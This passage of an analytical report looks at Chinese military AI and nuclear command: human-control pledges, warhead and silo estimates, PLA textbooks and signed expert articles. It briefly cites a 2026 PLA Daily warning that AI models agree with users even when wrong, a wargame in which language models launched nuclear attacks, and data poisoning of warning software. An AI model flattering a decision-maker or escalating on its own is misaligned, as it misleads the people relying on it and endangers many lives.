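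Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the U.S. treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He does not name nuclear weapons in that report, but the understanding ought to cover a nuclear strike, which is a major military operation. However, "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who only switches on a system has been involved in what it does next. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

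| Date | Statement | What humans should control | Nuclear weapons named? | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2021 | Position paper | "Relevant weapon systems" | No | Wrote it |
| Sept. 2024 | Seoul summit | All actions concerning nuclear use | Yes | Did not sign |
| Nov. 2024 | Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Affirmed it with the United States |
| Apr. 2025 | Submission to the UN | "Relevant weapon systems" | No | Wrote it |
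| Nov. 2025 | White paper, section on military AI | "All relevant weapons systems" | No | Wrote it |
| Dec. 2025 | UN resolution | Nuclear command and communications systems | Yes | Abstained |
| Nov. 2026 | Shenzhen | Major military operations, with a human "involved" | No | Agreed, by the American account |

### How outsiders count the force

In February 2026 the American government accused China of having "massively expanded" its nuclear arsenal, according to The Standard's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal*. The main public numbers come from the U.S. Defense Department, which draws on unpublished intelligence, and from independent researchers such as Kristensen and Korda. The researchers study commercial satellite pictures, count launchers, and estimate how many warheads each type of missile carries. They also use the department's figures, so agreement between the two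 sources is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Silos are the easiest part of the force to count because silo fields are visible from space, and the total of about 320 new ones is fairly reliable. It is less certain how many hold missiles, but in its 2025 report the Defense Department judged that China had probably loaded more than 100. Warhead numbers are estimates, because nobody can count warheads from a photograph. The department put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, and independent researchers estimate about 620 now, compared with about 290 in 2019.

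The department's figure of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 is a forecast and should not count as evidence of what China has already built. China added about 330 warheads in the seven years after 2019, or 47 a year. To get from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 at the start of 2030, it would have to add 95 a year, about twice as many. That is possible, and the empty silos could hold new warheads.

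Alert practice is even harder to check. Kristensen and Korda's estimate that about 34 warheads are on missiles is uncertain, but if it and the Pentagon's figure for the silos are both roughly right, most of the missiles in the new silos have no warheads on them. Crews would have to fetch and fit the warheads before launching, which they could not do in the few minutes that launch on warning allows, however good the satellites are. A force in this condition would fit the government's word "moderate", and it could move toward launch on warning without building more silos.

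### Where the textbooks match the force

| What the textbooks asked for | What outsiders observe | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic early warning (both books) | Infrared satellites and large ground radars | Good |
| Mobile missiles combined with silos (SMS 2020) | Road-mobile launchers and about 320 new silos | Good |
| A larger share of intercontinental missiles (SMS 2013) | 50–60 such missiles in 2015; probably more than 100 in the new silos alone | Good |
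| Rapid response (both books) | Solid-fuel missiles in silos, but most warheads apparently in storage | Partial |
| Constant high alert (SMS 2020) | About 34 warheads on missiles; the government calls the alert "moderate" | Poor for nuclear missiles |
| A "lean and effective" nuclear force (SMS 2020) | Twice as many warheads as in 2019 | Poor |
| Intelligent technology for the Rocket Force (SMS 2020) | No public sign of it in nuclear command | Untestable |

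The clearest match between the books and China's observed forces is early warning, which AMS's strategists called for in 2013 and China has since built. The satellites' reported warning speed is less certain than their existence, because anyone can observe a satellite launch but few people outside China know how well the sensors work.

In 2019 the government assigned strategic early warning to the air force and did not list it among the Rocket Force's capabilities. The term may have referred mainly to radars for air defense. But if other services supply the missile warnings, software for assessing them could be in use even if no Rocket Force text mentions it.

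China's mobile forces also match the textbooks. In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the government cites its advance notice to other countries as proof of good faith. Mobile missiles alone would have been easy to predict, since China had been building them for decades. SMS 2020 also calls for a mix of mobile launchers and silos, which is a better test because foreigners did not know about the new silo fields when NDU published it.

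"Lean" fits badly with a force that has doubled in seven years and acquired hundreds of silos. The government used the word again in 2025 and 2026, so it is not a leftover from an old edition. Chinese officials may mean that the force has nothing superfluous, given what they think it must survive. If so, no outside count could contradict them.

NDU's deletions were a better guide to the buildup. Its editors removed three limits on the nuclear force in 2020, and the force then grew quickly, while the government kept promising the "minimum level" throughout. The changes between two editions of a textbook would have been more useful than the white papers to a reader trying to foresee the buildup. The white papers remain better evidence on no first use, where the government is making a promise to other states.

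These checks don't help with what the textbooks say about AI in nuclear command. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the software in a command post. Indirect signs are ambiguous too. If American intelligence learned that a missile alert now reaches China's leaders in two minutes instead of three or four, a program that sorts radar tracks could explain the improvement, but so could a better satellite or a faster data link. Diplomatic promises to keep the decision in human hands are no easier to check, because a leader would be keeping the promise whether he accepted a program's advice or ignored it.

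The UN resolution put the subject on the 2026 agenda of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. If China published the national policy that the resolution asks for, foreigners could learn which steps before a launch decision China reserves for people, though they still could not inspect the software. China's position paper, the Lima affirmation and the 2025 white paper do not specify those steps.

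## What individual officers and scholars add in their own names

China's government has never specified which steps before a nuclear launch it reserves for people, and the strategy books don't discuss the question. Officers and scholars who publish under their own names come closer to addressing it. Two scholars at NDU have asked whether a machine should have the authority to fire.

### Should a machine be able to fire?

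In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025, Rong and Hu (2025) see a dilemma in artificial general intelligence (AGI). They write that intelligent weapons will deter much less if people keep the authority to fire them, but that if machines get the authority, human lives will depend on things "that have no relation to them". They don't explain why human control would weaken deterrence, but presumably an enemy can hope that a human commander will hesitate or die before giving the order.

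Rong and Hu argue that AI "must remain subject to human control" because people may misuse it in a moment of passion and because it picks up the biases of those who train it. China's government had taken the same position on weapon systems in 2021. Two months before the article appeared, Xi Jinping had affirmed it for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rong and Hu also concede that human control weakens deterrence, a point that appears in neither of the strategy books nor in the government's statements.

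Nuclear weapons are a small part of the argument. Rong and Hu use nuclear deterrence as their example of a threat too powerful to carry out, and they credit Cornell University with a wargame in which large language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks". They do not discuss how China commands its own nuclear forces. The article is very hard to use as evidence of doctrine because all four section headings and much of the text are questions.

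Hu held the rank of major general and led the design of the first large system the PLA built for running wargames on computers, and Xi personally signed the order for one of his commendations. Still, the article establishes only that two scholars at the PLA's top university were thinking about AGI and that editors let them publish. It ran on page 7, in a column on intelligentized warfare that had already passed 70 installments by April 2023. The person who translated it for the forum LessWrong takes it as a sign that people at the very top in China may be thinking strategically about AGI, but found no visible follow-up to it.

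An author's rank can mislead in the same way. Sun, born in 1936, is a major general and a researcher at AMS, where he once headed the institute for operations research. His article on military AI in a technical journal (Sun 2026) draws on a long career, but it does not commit AMS to anything.

### Three views of the danger to nuclear forces

Xu Lin and two co-authors published "Artificial Intelligence: A Key Variable for Global Strategic Stability" in the *PLA Daily* on July 20, 2021. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, gives their names but not their posts. Alex Lewis Richter, a Berkeley student who surveyed Chinese expert writing for the Jamestown Foundation in 2025, cites the article's warning that drone swarms could get through layered air defenses and destroy so much of a country's nuclear force that only one side's destruction would be assured. Richter also cites its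 warning about data poisoning, in which an enemy shows or hides information so that a program draws the wrong conclusion. For example, an enemy might run the same harmless-looking exercise for years until the program learned to ignore it.

Richter credits the first warning to the *PLA Daily*, but the footnote cites a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in a foreign affairs journal. The phrase "unilaterally assured destruction" may therefore be theirs.

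The warning applies an old worry to a newer weapon, the swarm. AMS's strategists wrote in 2013 that American conventional weapons could destroy Chinese nuclear missiles on the ground.

Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), take the opposite view. Jia lectures at China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang is an associate professor at Peking University. They describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They argue that it strengthens conventional deterrence between major powers and leaves the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence intact. The Jamestown Foundation survey, which seems to cite the same article, gives some of the reasons. Drones with conventional warheads cannot do much to a hardened silo and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Mobile launchers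 can hide in mountains, and submarines can hide in oceans.

Jia and Wang, both civilians, are closer to NDU's 2020 textbook than many officers are. Writing in the same year, they expect AI to produce an "informatized war based on intelligent units", and the textbook describes an informatized war with intelligentized features. The textbook does not include their prediction that AI will favor decentralized command networks at the campaign and tactical levels, where units could keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters. They do not extend this prediction to strategic command, so it does not conflict with the leadership's monopoly on nuclear decisions.

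Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the foreign ministry's China Institute of International Studies, addressed nuclear command most directly. In April 2025 he argued on the news site The Paper that bringing AI into nuclear command systems will raise the risk of escalation through miscalculation, technical weaknesses and unintended steps. Eight months later China abstained on the UN resolution that demanded human control over those systems. The ministry was evidently willing to let one of its scholars warn about the danger in public while it declined to commit itself.

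### Software that helps a commander decide

The articles on command are more optimistic. In a June 2022 *PLA Daily* article, Zhou Guohui and two co-authors urged the PLA to integrate AI into command and decision-making faster. Yuan cites them for four expected benefits: faster and more accurate data processing, a better picture of the battlefield, shorter decision times, and help with rehearsing operations. The article is a proposal, as its title shows, and it goes further than SMS 2020, which directs every service to pursue intelligentization but contains little on how a commander should use it.

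Li Teng and colleagues described the mechanism in the technical journal *Command Control & Simulation* in March 2026. They build on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. The side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has understood the situation. Yuan cites their article and one from 2025 for the idea that AI can improve all four steps through "intelligent sensing, intelligent judgment, intelligent decision-making, and intelligent action".

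In missile warning, sensing would mean detecting a rocket's heat, and judgment would mean distinguishing a missile from a satellite launch. Few people would object to software that helped with either. "Intelligent decision-making" could mean a program that lists options for the CMC or one that chooses among them, and the Lima affirmation permits only the first for nuclear weapons. The phrase applies to command in general, so it may not have been meant to cover nuclear weapons.

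A later *PLA Daily* article, from December 31, 2024, assigns the roles differently. The Week (2025) reported that it favored having humans plan and AI execute, on the grounds that AI works within the limits of its algorithms and often lacks originality. AI would then help mainly after the decision, whereas Zhou and his co-authors want its help beforehand. In nuclear command, help before the decision would mean software that assesses a warning, while help afterwards would mean software that carries an order to the crews, as the PLA's automated network has done for decades.

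| Article | Main claim and its form | SMS 2013 | SMS 2020 | Official statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and Hu, 2025 | Human control weakens deterrence but must stay (mostly questions) | Nothing | Nothing | Same rule, nothing on its cost |
| Zhang Gaosheng, 2025 | AI in nuclear command raises the risk of escalation (forecast) | Nothing | Nothing | Weaker: AI can threaten strategic stability |
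| Xu and co-authors, 2021 | Swarms and poisoned data threaten nuclear forces (forecast) | Weaker: conventional strikes do, without AI | Nothing in its discussion of AI | Weaker: AI can threaten strategic stability |
| Jia and Wang, 2020 | AI leaves nuclear deterrence stable (analysis and forecast) | Nothing | Nothing on stability, similar on the form of war | The opposite |
| Zhou and co-authors, 2022 | The PLA should bring AI into command faster (proposal) | Weaker: informatized command | Weaker: intelligentization in general | Weaker: AI in the armed forces in general |
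| Li and colleagues, 2026 | AI can improve every step of the loop (technical analysis) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing on speed, but weapons must stay under human control |

### Surveys of expert writing

Six articles are too few to show what Chinese experts generally think. The best-known larger study is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. He read 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, written by PLA officers and researchers, defense engineers, and academics who work on new technology.

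Many of these writers thought AI gave China a unique chance to match or overtake the United States militarily, but many also worried that the PLA was behind. According to CSET, several questioned whether the PLA could build AI that its users could trust, protect its networks, or keep communications working in a high-intensity war. They also mentioned poor military data, a shortage of high-end sensors, and weak testing standards. Bresnick reported separately that many feared AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even nuclear escalation.

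These doubts matter a great deal for nuclear command, which depends on sensors, secure networks and software that has passed realistic tests. But the 59 articles are not a representative sample of opinion in the officer corps, and they predate the widespread use of language models. Some of the complaints may also be requests for funding, since an engineer who works on sensors has an interest in reporting that the PLA needs better ones.

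RAND (2026) covers more recent material, up to about mid-2025. Its team, which included Michael Chase, who had analyzed AMS's book a decade earlier, studied PLA publications and statements. They concluded that the PLA treats the integration of AI as central to intelligentization, which it hopes will help it match or surpass the American military by mid-century. Publications are better evidence of what the PLA intends than of what it has achieved. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, found that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, partly because they lack systematic data.

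Most writers favor leaving decisions to people. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, CNA found that many Chinese authors, apparently influenced by Marx and Mao, held that people would remain the decisive factor in war because machines lack ingenuity and war is a conflict between human beings. A minority expected machines to replace people completely because future combat would be too fast and complex for humans. Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study of the PLA debate, describes a middle position whose adherents expect "joint human-machine decision-making" to become the norm, with people moving back from the front to set strategy and direct campaigns.

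Surveys that concentrate on nuclear weapons find more disagreement. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) is an annotated bibliography, compiled because the Chinese literature was growing. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found few concrete details on nuclear command in SMS 2020 and turned to academics instead. Several of these academics were hopeful. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other, but also warned that the United States could use AI to find Chinese and Russian mobile launchers, which would weaken the threat of retaliation.

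Articles on military AI often include both hopes and fears, and a survey may report only one. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University wrote an article in 2022 on military AI and strategic stability. Saalman cites it for the hope that AI will make early warning more reliable, and later for its concerns. Yuan cites an article by Zhang with the same title only for the dangers, such as shorter decision times and the difficulty of predicting what another country's AI will do.

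Saalman also points out that Chinese academics draw heavily on Western writing, especially about American systems. A Chinese author's list of uses for AI in nuclear command may therefore come from an American think tank. An American analyst who cites that list as evidence of Chinese thinking would then be citing partly American ideas.

### Would software reduce false alarms?

Chinese specialists disagree about using AI for missile warning. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, supporters argue that commanders could be overwhelmed by data during an attack, and that software could screen it and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time. Some also expect programs to suggest responses. Critics reply that there are almost no examples of nuclear war for a program to learn from.

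Simple arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose a program examines 500 rocket launches around the world each year and mistakes one in a thousand for an attack on China. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at China, so every alarm so far would have been false, and a leader who received one would have good reason to doubt it. Engineers could make the program less likely to raise an alarm, but then it would be more likely to miss a real attack.

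Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, reports that Chinese strategists seem to worry more about missing an attack than about false alarms, which the PLA has experienced less than the American and Russian militaries have. If the people who set the program's threshold share that worry, they would probably accept more false alarms. Kania treats AI in China's nuclear command as something the PLA "may choose in the future", and cites no doctrine that requires it.

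### How two academics became "Beijing's perspective"

Other accounts are less careful. Yuan writes that "from Beijing's perspective" American military AI, including better command systems, would undermine stability in a crisis, drive an arms race and raise the risk of nuclear use. A reader would take this as the Chinese government's view and look in the notes for a government document or a PLA text.

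The first note in the passage cites an American report by Peter Hays for the Federation of American Scientists. The second reads "Chinese sources here", evidently an unfilled placeholder. The third does cite a Chinese article, Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, but for a related claim, that American surveillance could expose China's launchers to attack.

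Ding and Jiang work at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and at Fudan University, and neither is an officer or an official. Shanghai's social science program funded their research. They argue that American AI could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and "may" set off an arms race. They want China to improve its ability to fight intelligentized wars, but also to promote international rules and look for areas of cooperation with the United States. Yuan's English sentence describes their analysis and advice as "Beijing's perspective."

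The Jamestown Foundation survey almost certainly relies on the same article, but credits it to the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, whose journal printed it. The survey reports that American AI will drive up the requirements for a "strong strategic deterrent system" and trigger Chinese countermeasures. Xi used the quoted phrase in his report to the party congress in October 2022, where he listed such a system as a goal alongside unmanned intelligent forces. Anyone who recognized his words could easily conclude that the leadership, rather than two academics, had connected China's nuclear buildup with AI in American nuclear command.

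A researcher who found the claim in both places might also think one confirmed the other, although both come from a single article.

The claim may still be roughly right. In its November 2025 white paper, the government listed AI among the technologies that threaten strategic stability, but that statement is much more general and appeared months after Ding and Jiang's article.

The survey's summary has more direct implications for China's own forces when it states that progress toward launch on warning increases "Beijing's impetus" to use AI on the data that inform nuclear decisions. The body of the survey cites the U.S. Defense Department on the early-warning system and a 2021 article in a Chinese journal on what AI could do with its data. The inference about Beijing's motives is Richter's. It is sensible, but the summary omits Richter's admission in the conclusion that China has been opaque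 about any such plans.

Newspapers are even quicker to present a single article as the military's view. The Week's headline presented the December 2024 article as what the PLA "believes". In 2026 a *PLA Daily* article warned that AI models tend to agree with their users, even when the users are obviously wrong, and that this could damage "the quality of command decisions". The South China Morning Post attributed the warning to China's military. The warning is serious for nuclear command, where a program might agree with a leader who already expects an attack instead of checking that judgment. But publication in the *PLA Daily* does not make the warning an order to anyone who builds such programs.

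### When articles came before the textbooks

Individual writers discussed intelligentized warfare at least two years before the government mentioned it and three years before NDU's revised textbook covered it, so a reader who ignored signed writing would have learned of it late. In 2015 China's defense white paper still described war as moving toward informatization. By 2017, when Kania published a report on intelligentization, "certain PLA thinkers" already foresaw a battlefield "singularity", according to a summary on the China Aerospace Studies Institute's website. They meant the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. In July 2018 three writers in the *PLA Daily* urged the force to meet the challenge of intelligentized warfare with new concepts. The government first mentioned such warfare in 2019, according to a paper published by Japan's Ministry of Defense,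 and NDU wrote it into much of its textbook in 2020.

Xi called for faster military intelligentization at the party congress in October 2017, so officers and scholars writing in 2018 were following the leadership, even though they wrote before the textbook adopted the idea. An article published after such a speech may predict the next edition well simply because its authors and the textbook's editors have the same instructions.

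NDU's textbook also adopted only the commentators' term and general direction. It kept informatization in the leading position and described AI as a young field. An analyst who read about the singularity in 2017 and expected it to be central to the next textbook would have been wrong, though such misses are easier to forget than the articles that proved right.

The precedent is even weaker for nuclear command, because NDU's teaching on nuclear forces changes more slowly than its technical vocabulary. Kania quotes NDU's 2015 edition as requiring strategic missile units to always be in "a state of high alert", so the similar demand in the 2020 edition was at least five years old. NDU could add "intelligentized" to dozens of sentences without reconsidering who may order a launch.

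Rong and Hu deserve more attention than most commentators because they work for NDU, which publishes the textbook and could ask someone like Hu to write on AI for the next edition. Even then, the drafting team would edit the chapter, and it would have to agree with whatever the CMC had approved by then.

The commentators agree on the general direction but not on command, which makes forecasting less safe. Colonel Liu Xiaoguang titled part of an essay for foreign readers "The inevitability of the evolution of intelligent warfare", and *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that a 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary used the same idea to urge the PLA to adopt AI faster. But *PLA Daily* also printed the warning about programs that flatter their users that year, so an officer who wanted software to assess missile warnings and a colleague who distrusted it could both find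 support in the newspaper.
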